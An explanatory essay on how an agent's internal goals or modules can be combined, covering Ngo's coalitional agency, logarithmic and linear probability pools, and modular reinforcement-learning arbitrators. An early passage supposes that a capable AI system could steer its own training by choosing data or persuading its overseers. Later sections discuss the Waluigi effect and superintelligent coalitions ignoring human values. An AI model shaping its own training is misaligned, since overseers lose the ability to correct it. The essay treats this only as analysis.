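Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. It also assumes that the agent has a general aim of making its goals simpler and more consistent, and that this aim has to bargain with the others. Its third assumption is that outside rewards and penalties affect how well each goal can bargain but don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

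An agent like this depends heavily on its early history. A simple goal can keep its influence long after other goals have become more sophisticated, if it gained that influence early enough. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. He also compares such agents to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power.

Ngo discusses an objection to each assumption. The assumption that a goal inside an AI system understands its situation is a strong one, and he finds it less plausible for simpler goals. Training might also change a system's goals regardless of any bargains between them, although he thinks a capable system could influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge. Nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains, so a later version may break an earlier version's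 promise if keeping it requires a sacrifice. His tentative answer, which resembles Ainslie's account of willpower, is that an agent that breaks its past selves' commitments can't expect its future selves to keep its own. He calls the approach "all speculative and vague", and one reader complained that it doesn't explain what a goal is.

Ngo's case against the weighted sum starts from the all-or-nothing problem in the ten-hour example, but with Alice and Bob sharing a cake instead of two drives sharing a day. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo adds that the weighted sum uses utilities that only Alice and Bob know, so each can gain by lying about them.

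Critics have made several replies:

- People who really value cake in proportion to its size should welcome a gamble. If cake is equally likely to turn out cheaper to make for Alice or for Bob, an agent that gives all of it to the cheaper one to serve provides both with more cake on average than a fixed split would. If extra cake is worth less and less to them, the weighted sum divides it anyway.
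- Alice and Bob should want a deal that wastes nothing, and by the reasoning behind Critch's theorem, such a deal amounts to maximising some weighted sum.
- A single agent could work out what a coalition would endorse and do that, without being made of parts.
- A coalition might be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything.

Ngo accepts the first reply, but answers that the gamble gives Alice and Bob a reason to misstate how much it takes to serve them, and to leave if they learn they will get no cake. He thinks a random leader would be much worse for the members than a good bargain, and that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to lose out to those that don't.

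Lying is a less serious problem when an engineer writes the parts' utilities, because the engineer can read them directly. Parts that develop their own goals during training may be able to misrepresent those goals.

### Procedures that give parts no reason to lie

Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it honestly. Ngo's main example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal, because the other person will take the better one. The rule isn't perfect, because a cutter who knows the other person only wants the icing can cut a small piece with all the icing and keep the rest.

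He lists some other simple possibilities:

- Each subagent has sole control over one type of decision.
- Chance determines which subagent makes each decision.
- The subagents vote between two options.
- One subagent chooses another to make the decision.
- The agent uses different procedures for different types of decision.

A procedure can encourage honesty without protecting a minority drive. In a vote between two options, neither A nor B gains by voting dishonestly, but A still wins every time. Giving B sole control of the evenings protects it better than a vote or a lottery, since A can't take them away.

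Ngo suggests that subagents bargain over which procedure to use rather than what to do in each situation. A complete plan could in theory be better for everyone, but nobody can foresee every situation, and the plan would be useless in the ones they missed. Nash bargaining could still choose between procedures, although he doesn't know of much work on this.

For a full agent, Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each of three jobs. A prediction market would form its beliefs. Subagents would buy shares in claims they thought were more probable than the price implied and sell shares in those they thought were less probable, so they would profit from being right. An auction would choose its plans, because a plan usually needs control over many steps. Subagents would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earned, so a sensible subagent would never bid more than it expected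 to collect. Voting would settle its values, because no later event shows which values were correct, so bets on them could never pay out. He favours the proportional chances voting that Newberry and Ord use, though he notes that it encourages delegates to open with extreme demands.

Voting by proportional chances would protect a minority drive, but the market and the auction might not. A drive that predicts badly would lose its money and therefore its influence, much as B loses weight under Critch's theorem. A drive with little money could also be outbid when it urgently needed something. A guaranteed minimum income would be one way to prevent this, but Ngo's outline doesn't include one.

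### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

Ngo also draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a firm prediction. On this theory, a hungry person predicts that they will eat, and makes the prediction come true by finding food. He thinks the theory doesn't explain how goals inside one agent compete and bargain.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a mathematical model from this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Each part is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the more probability it gives an outcome, the more it favours that outcome. An outcome's utility to a part is the natural logarithm of the probability the part gives it, known as the log score. An outcome with a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51, while one with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.21. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because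 developers train language models to maximise the log probability of real text.

They compare two ways to combine the parts. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P(o) = w₁ × P₁(o) + w₂ × P₂(o) + …

The logarithmic pool is a weighted product:

P(o) = P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … ÷ Z

Here o is an outcome, the weights w sum to one, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the logarithmic pool takes a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, as Harsanyi's rule does. But the pool then turns these sums back into probabilities, while an agent that follows Harsanyi's rule always picks the option with the highest sum.

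Suppose two drives, A and B, have equal weights and three options: a day for A, a day for B, or a joint plan that suits both. A's distribution is P₁ = (0.4, 0.0001, 0.5999) and B's is P₂ = (0.0001, 0.4, 0.5999). The logarithmic pool gives a day for A a score of √(0.4 × 0.0001) = 0.0063, a day for B the same score, and the joint plan a score of √(0.5999 × 0.5999) = 0.5999. Dividing each score by their total, 0.6125, gives the last row of the table.

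| | Day for A | Day for B | Joint plan | A's average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0.01% | 59.99% | −0.67 |
| B alone | 0.01% | 40% | 59.99% | −3.99 |
| Linear pool | 20% | 20% | 59.99% | −2.33 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1% | 1% | 98% | −0.60 |

Compared with acting alone, A and B each lose about 1.66 under the linear pool and gain about 0.07 under the logarithmic pool.

The linear pool works like a random dictatorship, so the day for B keeps a 20% chance, however much A dislikes it. The logarithmic pool makes an option unlikely if either part strongly dislikes it. Any part with positive weight can veto an option by giving it a probability of exactly zero, because the pool then gives it zero too.

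Lee and colleagues derive both rules from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared. The logarithmic pool minimises the version that grows when the agent does things to which a part assigns very low probability, and the linear pool minimises the version that grows when the agent leaves out things to which a part assigns high probability. The logarithmic pool is therefore better at preventing actions that a drive strongly disfavours, and the linear pool is better at including some of those it favours.

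The veto does little to protect a low-weight part. If B has a weight of 0.01 and gives an option a probability of one in ten thousand, this multiplies the option's score by 0.0001^0.01, or about 0.91, which barely affects its chances. Only a probability of exactly zero blocks the option, and the theorems assume that no part ever gives an outcome a probability of zero.

A part can also gain influence in a logarithmic pool by being extreme. Suppose A has a weight of 0.7 and assigns 90% probability to its preferred option, while B has a weight of 0.3 and assigns 99.9% to the only other option. The linear pool gives A's option 63%, but the logarithmic pool gives it only 37%. A moderate part could therefore gain by pretending to be extreme, the kind of dishonesty that Ngo's procedures are meant to prevent.

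### Mixtures and products of experts

Machine learning researchers use these rules to combine models, which they call experts. A mixture of experts averages the models' probabilities, as the linear pool does. A product of experts, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1999, multiplies them and rescales the result. As *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (2012) explains, Hinton wanted to model data that satisfy many constraints at once, and each expert in a product can enforce one of them. *Training capsules as a routing-weighted product of expert neurons* (2019) compares a mixture to a logical "or", since one expert is enough to make an outcome likely, and a product to a logical "and", since any expert can rule an outcome out.

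Products also tend to be sharper. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) notes that a product can combine many vague experts into a precise distribution. Hinton's original product doesn't use weights that sum to one, so it becomes more confident even if the experts are identical. If two experts each give one of two options a 60% probability, their product gives it 69%, while a logarithmic pool of the same experts stays at 60%.

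Many neural networks end by turning a list of scores into probabilities, and adding such scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Lee and colleagues argue that their theory therefore covers most networks of this type, whenever the final scores are a sum of contributions from different parts.

### When every part gains

They count a combination as successful if each part's average log score is at least as high under the pool as under its own distribution. They call such a group unanimously compositional, or strictly unanimous if every part's score is higher under the pool.

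Strict unanimity is impossible with only two outcomes. If a part gives an outcome a probability of x and the pool gives it p, the part's gain is

(p − x) × log(x / (1 − x))

A part therefore gains only if the pool makes its preferred outcome more likely than the part itself does. But the pool's probability always lies between those of the two parts. If one part gives an outcome 60% and the other gives it 90%, the pool with equal weights gives it 79%, so the first part gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the parts prefer different outcomes, both lose.

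Strict unanimity is also impossible under the linear pool, whatever the number of outcomes. The proof uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A part's gain is

its own entropy − the pool's entropy − the KL divergence of the pool from the part

If the parts' distributions differ, the average distribution has more entropy than the parts have on average, and the KL divergence is never negative. The weighted average of the parts' gains is therefore negative, so at least one part loses.

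With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can make every part better off. Lee and colleagues give an example where all parts strongly favour a shared outcome, and each also gives a little probability to a private outcome that the others consider almost impossible. The product nearly eliminates the private outcomes, so the shared one gets almost all the probability. A and B's joint plan works the same way.

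This theorem gives a minority limited protection. For any weights short of giving one part everything, it guarantees that some group of parts would all gain, but not that a particular group gains under every set of weights. If A's weight rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.3, the logarithmic pool gives A's day about 5%, B's day about 0.2% and the joint plan about 95%. A now gains 0.13, but B loses 0.29. With these two distributions, B gains only if its weight is at least about 0.43.

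Some groups fail the test under any weights. Suppose three parts each give 98% to a different outcome and 1% to each of the other two. A part gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 98%, which the pool can do for at most one part. With equal weights, each part loses about 3. A shared outcome can make agreement possible without being anyone's favourite, but each part must prefer it to what it gets on average alone.

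### A part's own parts

A drive may itself consist of smaller drives. The logarithmic pool doesn't change if a part is replaced by several smaller ones that share its weight and combine to give the same distribution. Splitting a part therefore doesn't give it more influence, whereas it can under some of the voting rules for moral theories.

But even when a part gains, the smaller parts inside it may lose. Suppose drive A consists of two smaller drives with equal weights. One assigns about 98.5% probability to a day for A, and the other assigns about 99.3% to the joint plan. With the right small probabilities for the remaining outcomes, their logarithmic pool is exactly A's distribution. When A joins B, A gains 0.07, but the smaller drive that favours a day for A loses about 4.1. The other loses about 0.16, because the pool of A and B assigns the joint plan a slightly lower probability than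 that drive does.

A person might join a demanding company and be better off overall, while their desire for sleep is worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, even to a group in which every member gains. Whether every member gains therefore depends on how finely someone divides the group.

The model also doesn't determine what the parts are. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of different parts, with almost any weights. To split a distribution in two, someone can choose nearly any distribution for one part and then calculate the other. They present this as a strength, because a person may have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. But it also prevents researchers from identifying a network's parts from its output. They would need other evidence, such as separate circuits or patterns of behaviour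 that persist across many situations.

### Does the log score measure welfare?

The entropy formula implies that a part can gain only if the pool is more concentrated than the part's own distribution. In the worked example, A's entropy is 0.67 and the pool's is 0.11. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.49 from this difference of 0.56 gives A's gain of 0.07.

Concentrating probability can raise a part's score even without cooperation. Suppose A ignores B, squares its own probabilities and rescales them. A day for A becomes 31% likely and the joint plan 69%, and A's average log score rises by 0.04. If A chose the joint plan every time, its score would rise by 0.16, more than twice its gain from joining B. The proof about smaller parts relies on the same effect, because sharpening any non-uniform distribution raises its score, as judged by the original distribution. *Composition of Memory Experts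 for Diffusion World Models* (2026) reports that ordinary products of experts show this tendency in practice, concentrating probability around outcomes the experts share.

Whether sharpening helps A depends on why A gives a 40% probability to a day for itself. If A prefers the joint plan and chooses a day for itself only by mistake, the pool corrects the mistake. But A may want both, as an animal wants both food and water. In that case, the logarithmic pool raises A's measured welfare even though it cuts the chance of a day for A from 40% to 1%.

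One way to count variety as valuable is to add a distribution's entropy to its average log score. This cancels the two entropy terms in the formula, so a part's gain becomes minus the KL divergence, which is never positive. No part could gain by joining a pool, so strict unanimity would be impossible with any number of outcomes. The main positive result therefore depends on a measure of welfare in which variety has no value.

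The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, because training computes the log score on text from outside the model, whereas in the welfare test the pool generates the outcomes. The pool can therefore raise a part's score just by sticking to outcomes that the part finds very likely.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. After developers train a language model to be helpful or kind, users sometimes find it easier to make the model behave in the opposite way. In the paper, Luigi is a kind persona, Waluigi is a persona with opposing preferences, and both are parts of a logarithmic pool.

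Suppose training increases Luigi's weight but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. Developers often penalise large changes to preserve a model's other abilities. The weights of the parts that oppose Luigi must then rise to offset the increase, and the theorem gives a minimum for how much.

For example, suppose Waluigi's preferences are exactly opposite to Luigi's and equally strong, and a third part is neutral. Training raises Luigi's weight by 0.10, but the overall behaviour is allowed to move only as far as an increase of 0.04 would normally move it. Waluigi's weight then has to rise by at least 0.06 to cancel the rest, so the neutral part loses at least 0.16.

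The opposing weights don't have to rise if another friendly part can lose weight. For example, if the model has a second persona almost identical to Luigi, training can raise Luigi's weight by 0.10 and lower the other's by the same amount. The behaviour hardly changes and Waluigi gains nothing. This is consistent with the theorem's inequality, but it contradicts the text's claim that strengthening Luigi necessarily strengthens an opponent. The paper also states a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing part and no other part loses weight. That can't happen while Luigi gains, because the weights sum to one and Waluigi would have to lose.

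A second theorem supports bringing Waluigi out on purpose and then suppressing it. When training changes the model only slightly, how far it can reduce the chance of harmful behaviour depends on the directions in which it can push the model. Bringing out Waluigi adds a direction, and if that direction is new and related to the harmful behaviour, training can reduce that chance further while changing the model by the same amount. The comparison doesn't count the change needed to bring Waluigi out, or any harm the model might do in the meantime.

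Lee and colleagues warn that the analysis doesn't identify a mechanism in any real model. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and uses an approximation that holds only for small changes. Terms like "persona" and "Waluigi" refer to parts of the mathematical model, and these parts may not match any circuit or recognisable character inside a network. Lee and colleagues prove theorems but don't test them on trained models.

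### Should harmful parts be protected?

The unanimity test treats all parts alike. Lee and colleagues write that people have impulses towards violence and exploitation as well as desires for cooperation. A combination that made the violent impulse worse off would fail the test. Yet they advise suppressing one part, Waluigi, to protect people the model might harm. The two positions are compatible only if the test describes which combinations are stable, not which are good.

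Kulveit is more sympathetic to the parts. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, and he wants his own desires to cooperate and trust the whole. He would like a theory that can express what it means for an agent to be kind to its parts. Such kindness is easier to accept toward a drive like anger, which may be harmful in its current form but protects something worthwhile, than toward a part that wants only to hurt others.

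The choice of pool affects how much influence a harmful part has. Suppose such a part has a weight of 0.01 and nearly always chooses a disaster, while the rest of the agent gives that disaster a probability of one in a million. Under the linear pool, the disaster has about a 1% chance at every decision. Under the logarithmic pool, its chance stays close to one in a million, because the very low probability from the other parts outweighs the high probability from the harmful part.

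But people may want a minority part to survive inside an AI system. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo hopes that values friendly to humans could keep some influence even if the system's other goals became much more capable. He can usually fulfil his past selves' wishes easily because he now has more resources, and he hopes that advanced AI systems will treat humans the same way. He also warns against wishful thinking. One reader who liked the theory pointed out that a superintelligent coalition might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

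The logarithmic pool would do little to protect a friendly part with a small weight. Suppose the part has a weight of 0.01 and gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, while the rest of the agent gives it 50%. The pool still gives the disaster about 47%. A rule that protected the friendly part better, such as one that guaranteed it a share of decisions or gave it an effective veto, would also protect a harmful part of the same weight, unless someone could tell the two apart.

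Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with humans could also have influence because it could warn them about subagents that were not. The others might make concessions to prevent the warning, even if the aligned subagent never gave it. In bargaining terms, the possibility of a warning makes disagreement worse for the other subagents. The aligned subagent would lose this advantage if the others could silence it, or if humans could no longer act on the warning.

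## Modules that share one body

Engineers have built agents whose parts are separate learners, each with its own reward. In a test world that several research groups have used, a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single learner that tracks the rabbit, the food and the wolf has to learn what to do in 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 situations. If one module learns about the food and another about the wolf, each has to learn only 25 × 25 = 625, because it can ignore what the other tracks. But the rabbit can move in only one direction at a time, so the agent needs an aggregation rule. The part of the program that applies the rule is called the arbitrator.

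### Adding up the modules' scores

Reinforcement learners often score actions with Q-values. A module's Q-value for an action is its estimate of all the reward it will collect if the agent takes that action, with later rewards counting for less:

Q-value = reward now + discount × Q-value of the next action

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), every module sends its Q-value for each action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest total. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method, GM-Sarsa ("greatest mass"), in the same year. Both methods are weighted sums with equal weights.

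Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case in which the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food. The food module gets 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step. The wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. With a discount of 0.9, the Q-values are as follows. (Simpkins prints 0.72 instead of 0.62, which doesn't change the outcome.)

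| | Step right, towards the wolf and the food | Step left, away from both |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| Total | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Total if the food module's rewards are ten times larger | 7.60 | 7.15 |

The rabbit steps left and survives. If a programmer multiplies the food module's rewards by ten, the rabbit steps right and the wolf eats it. Any factor above 7.5 has this effect, although the food module's own preferences are the same as before.

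The total also depends on how the modules learn. With Q-learning, the best-known method, a module values each action as if the agent will take that module's highest-valued action at every later step. With Sarsa, a module learns from what the agent actually does next. Suppose food worth 1 is two steps away, and the wolf module always overrules the food module at the second step. A Q-learning food module values the first step at 0.9, and a Sarsa food module values it at 0. Russell and Zimdars showed that if every module uses Sarsa, the agent learns the policy with the highest total reward, and that Q-learning modules can lead it to a worse one.

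This guarantee covers only the total, so the best policy may still leave one module with nothing. Sarsa can also make a losing module easier to overrule. Once the food module has learned that the agent never takes the second step, it no longer scores the first step above the alternatives.

### Why no arbitrator can be ideal

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied Arrow's theorem to modular agents by treating the modules as voters and the choice of action as an election. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five properties that an ideal arbitrator would have. Four closely match Arrow's conditions: universality (it can handle any set of modules), unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. The fifth, scale invariance, means that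 multiplying one module's Q-values by a constant does not change the choice. With three or more actions, no arbitrator has all five properties.

Scale invariance causes the conflict, since adding up Q-values satisfies the other four conditions. In the rabbit's case, the sum works because the wolf module has 1.35 at stake and the food module only 0.18. A scale-invariant arbitrator has to make the same choice even if the food module's stake is 1.8 or 18, so it can't use the size of the stakes. It can use only how each module ranks the actions, and Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal method based on rankings alone.

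This argument holds only if the zero of each module's scale is as arbitrary as its unit. If every module's values were positive and had a meaningful zero, an arbitrator could multiply them together and keep all five properties. Nash bargaining does something similar, using the disagreement point as zero.

Programmers have a practical reason to want scale invariance. If one person writes the food module and another writes the wolf module, nothing ensures that a reward of 1 means the same in both. Someone then has to adjust the scales by hand every time a module changes.

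### Learning which module to obey

In Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q, the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner. At each step it picks a module, and the agent takes that module's preferred action. The arbitrator learns from its own reward. Every module also learns from the result, including those the arbitrator didn't pick, so a module that rarely gets control can still improve.

Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q against GM-Sarsa in the rabbit's world. An agent scored 1 for each step on which it ate, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. This score was also the arbitrator's reward. The modules' rewards were similar in size at first. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if a different programmer had written it. GM-Sarsa levelled off at a clearly lower score than before because, they explain, an additive agent then attends to the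 wolf and almost ignores food. Arbi-Q scored as well as it had before the change.

The arbitrator was unaffected because it never uses the modules' Q-values. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten doesn't change its preferred action, so the arbitrator still learns the same policy. When the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, Simpkins calculates that following the food module is worth 0.5 to the arbitrator and following the wolf module is worth 0.95. The arbitrator learns to give control to the wolf module when the wolf is near and to the food module when the wolf is far away.

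If the arbitrator has to track the whole world, its table of values must cover all 15,625 situations, as a single learner's would. The table is half as large as the single learner's because the arbitrator chooses between two modules instead of four directions, but much of the saving from using modules is lost. Arbi-Q also can't choose a compromise that no module ranks first, because the agent's action always comes from one module.

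### Is the arbitrator a dictator?

Bhat and colleagues called for a "benevolent dictator" to choose between modules. Simpkins and Isbell partly accept this description, writing that their design gives up the condition against dictators if the arbitrator counts as a special module.

Even if the arbitrator doesn't count as a module, each step has a dictator, because once the arbitrator has learned its policy, the module it picks in a given situation gets its preferred action, however strongly the others prefer a different one. No module dominates overall because the arbitrator picks different modules in different situations.

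The arbitrator keeps a strong module's large numbers from overriding a weak module, but the weak module has no protection from the arbitrator itself, whose reward need not be connected to the modules' rewards. If that reward gave no credit for food, the arbitrator would have no reason to follow the food module, and a rabbit that needed food would starve. Appetite is in a similar position in Korsgaard's reading of Plato.

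In the ten-hour example, suppose the arbitrator assigns the hours one at a time and gets a reward of 1 for each hour it gives A and 0.9 for each hour it gives B. It gives A all ten hours, as the weighted sum did. If its reward were instead the square root of A's hours plus the square root of B's, and it could see how many hours each had already had, it would learn to give them five each. So the programmer who writes the arbitrator's reward decides how much protection B has. Simpkins and Isbell offer only rules of thumb for writing that reward. One is to ask why the rabbit should eat or avoid the wolf at all, and they answer that it does both to live longer.

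### Obeying the module with the most to lose

In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) looked for a way to do without an arbitrator that has its own reward. Reinforcement learners normally use their values only to find the best action. Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that the values also show how much reward a module will lose if the agent does something else, and so where the module can compromise without losing much.

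His method, W-learning, obeys the module that would lose the most if the agent ignored it. Each module keeps a number W for each situation it can distinguish, and the highest W wins. After each step, every module except the winner compares what it expected with what it got:

loss = value it expected from its own action − (reward it received + discount × best value now open to it)

The module then moves its W towards this loss. Suppose a module expected 0.9, received nothing and can now expect 0.5 at best. With Humphrys's discount of 0.6, its loss is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. If its W rises above the winner's, it takes control, and the module it displaced starts to record losses of its own. The winner's W stays fixed. The winner loses nothing, so updating its W would push it towards zero, and control would keep switching between modules.

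A module can have a high W even when it isn't in danger. Humphrys explains that missing a large reward counts the same as suffering a punishment of that size.

The formula can leave a minority drive permanently unsatisfied because it measures only what a module loses from a single refusal, assuming that the agent will follow the module from the next step on. Suppose a drink is worth 1 to a thirst module whether the agent takes it now or later. The module's loss from one refusal is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A rival that loses 0.41 from each refusal will beat it at every step, and the agent will never drink. The thirst module can win only if its reward for drinking grows as the agent gets thirstier.

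### Three rules in a simulated house

Humphrys (1996) had already compared several rules in a conference paper with the same title as the thesis. He used an example with two modules and two actions.

| | Value to module 1 | Value to module 2 | Highest value | Largest loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

"Maximise the best happiness" picks the action with the highest value for any single module. Here that is action 1, which leaves module 2 with nothing. "Minimise the worst unhappiness", which W-learning approximates, picks action 2, because module 1 loses only 0.1 under action 2, while module 2 would lose 0.9 under action 1. "Maximise collective happiness" adds the modules' values for each action, as Q-decomposition does, and also picks action 2.

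The last two rules disagree when one action causes a small loss to many modules and the other causes a larger loss to one. Suppose one action causes a loss of 0.5 to a single module, and another causes a loss of 0.3 to each of three modules. The collective rule picks the first, since 0.5 is less than the total of 0.9, while the worst-loss rule picks the second. A collective rule can therefore sacrifice one drive to spare many others a small loss, even if that drive can never recover.

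Humphrys tested several methods on a simulated house robot that combined a vacuum cleaner, security camera and smoke alarm. It earned 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for reaching its charging point. It lost points for getting in the way of the family, for leaving a stranger unwatched and for letting a fire burn. The walls and entrances changed from run to run.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
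|---|---|
| One learner for everything | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities (fire, then people, then dirt) | 8.612 |
| Modules with an arbitrator that learns from the robot's overall score | 13.641 |
| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Maximise the best happiness | 15.313 |

All three modular methods easily beat the program with strict priorities, in which cleaning had to wait for every fire and every person. Humphrys took the learning arbitrator, an earlier relative of Arbi-Q, from work by Lin in 1993. W-learning scored about the same while storing about 1,600 values instead of 9.6 million.

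The rule that ignores the losing modules did best, which Humphrys attributes to the layout of the task. Nearly every module's goal was to move towards or away from something. When two actions were almost equally good for module 1, they were usually moves in similar directions, so they were almost equally good for module 2 as well. The house rarely produced cases like the one in the small example, where a slight detour for one module prevents a large loss for another.

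The result also depends on tuning. For both W-learning and best happiness, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, to find reward sizes that gave the whole robot a high score. The two searches produced very different rewards. Under W-learning, the module for keeping clear of the family and the fire module both had a reward of 0.67. Under best happiness, their rewards were 0.08 and 1.00, respectively.

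A likely reason is that the family module receives its reward on every step when nobody is in the way. At 0.67 a step and a discount of 0.6, that is worth 0.67/(1 − 0.6) = 1.68, more than the fire module's 1.00 for putting out a fire. Under best happiness, the family module would have won even when its reward was not at risk, so the search had to shrink that reward. W-learning didn't have this problem, because the module's loss is small whenever the robot is already clear of people. The experiment therefore compares the rules after a search has corrected for their faults, and it provides little evidence of how a weak module would fare under them if nobody had tuned its rewards.

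### The worst-loss rule in its pure form

W-learning finds its winner by trial and error, and the result can depend on which module leads first. Humphrys compares it to a town meeting where everyone agrees except one person, but giving in to that person may upset someone else even more, and so on. *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a later chapter of the thesis, recommends calculating the answer directly if all the modules can score the same actions. For each action, the arbitrator works out how far every module would fall short of its own best action. It then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

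The worst-loss rule differs from helping whichever module is worst off, a principle Humphrys takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Under that principle, a module that expects almost nothing from any action would always be the worst off, so the agent would spend its time on a module it couldn't help. Under the worst-loss rule, that module has no influence because it loses nothing no matter what the agent does.

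In the ten-hour example, A would like all ten hours and so would B. If A gets *h* hours, A falls short by 10 − *h* and B by *h*. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *h* = 5, so each drive gets five hours. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 play no part, and B would also get five hours with a weight of 0.01. If the designer multiplies each loss by the drive's weight, the condition becomes

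0.7(10 − *h*) = 0.3*h*

and *h* = 7. That is the same split that Nash bargaining produced.

Unlike Nash bargaining, the rule depends on the drives' units. If each hour counts as 10 for B, its unweighted loss is 10*h*, and A gets only 10/11 of an hour. Humphrys acknowledges that a single module can take over completely if the differences between its Q-values are large enough. In W-learning, a designer makes a module stronger by increasing these differences.

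The rule also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the only options are six hours for A and two for B, or four for A and five for B. The largest loss is 3 under the first option and 2 under the second, so the rule picks the second. Now add the option of giving A all ten hours. A's losses on the first two options rise to 4 and 6, while B would lose 5 under the new one. The rule now picks six hours for A and two for B, which gives B three fewer hours than before. A drive can therefore gain when an option it prefers is added, even if that option isn't chosen.

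Under the worst-loss rule, installing a module twice doesn't increase its influence, because the copy has the same losses as the original. Under an additive rule, installing the food module twice doubles its influence.

The five-hour split requires an arbitrator that can choose a division of the day as one action. If the drives settled each hour separately, with an hour worth 1 to each, the loss would be 1 whichever drive won. Every hour would be a tie, and because the rule keeps no record of earlier losses, one drive could win all ten.

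Humphrys was more interested in modules that need control only now and then. *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis's last sketch for extending the method, describes specialists that watch for disasters. Their W-values are low nearly everywhere, which leaves a general module in charge, but rise near a danger, so that the specialists block the general module. A module also drops out when another does its job well enough, and comes back if that other module fails. In one extension, a strong module can call on a weak one. A good exploring module might almost never win for itself and still act often because stronger modules call on it, but it would have this extra control only while it served the stronger modules' goals.

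### Arbitrators that mix the modules' advice

*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) combines the additive approach with Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator, GRACIAS, uses the agent's overall reward to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted total. This is the plain sum if all the weights are always equal, and Arbi-Q if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

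Gupta and colleagues compared the three methods in a rabbit world, on a racetrack and in the Atari game Qbert, training each five times. When the modules' reward scales didn't match, the plain sum settled on poor behaviour. Arbi-Q was unaffected by scale, as Simpkins and Isbell had found, but it learned slowly and also ended with poor behaviour. GRACIAS did best in all three settings. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the plain sum, because they deliberately chose mismatched rewards on which it did badly, and their modules used Q-learning, which suits the plain sum less well than Sarsa does.

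The two studies disagree about how well Arbi-Q performs in the rabbit's world. In Gupta and colleagues' version, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly, so the food module can rarely take full control safely, and the rabbit goes hungry while the wolf module is in charge. Gupta and colleagues also note that in Simpkins and Isbell's graphs, Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer to learn than GM-Sarsa.

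Mixing solves the rabbit's problem because the wolf module rates all safe moves equally. The food module needs only enough weight to break ties between them, and it can then steer the rabbit most of the time. A small weight is therefore enough when the stronger drive is often indifferent. In the ten-hour example, A wants every hour, so the same small weight would get B nothing.

In Qbert, the plain sum did badly even when the scales matched. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each module's importance changes from one situation to the next, which fixed weights can't reflect. GRACIAS also worked when one module was already trained and the others were just starting, and the head start didn't keep the others from becoming useful. But it doesn't guarantee any module a minimum weight, so the arbitrator will learn to ignore a module if that raises the overall reward.

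*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) extended the comparison to sets of modules in which some apply written rules or look up similar past cases instead of learning from rewards. In four test environments, an arbitrator that averaged the modules' action probabilities learned more efficiently and less erratically than one that chose a single module at each step.

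Averaging of this kind is a linear pool, so it weakens prohibitions. Wolf and Musolesi describe, for example, a rule that gives stepping forward a probability of zero when lava is ahead. If that rule has a weight of 0.3 and the other modules give the step a probability of 50%, the agent still takes it 35% of the time. The arbitrator has to learn to give the rule almost all the weight near lava. Wolf and Musolesi found that training was safer with their method, but a logarithmic pool would have blocked the step at any positive weight.

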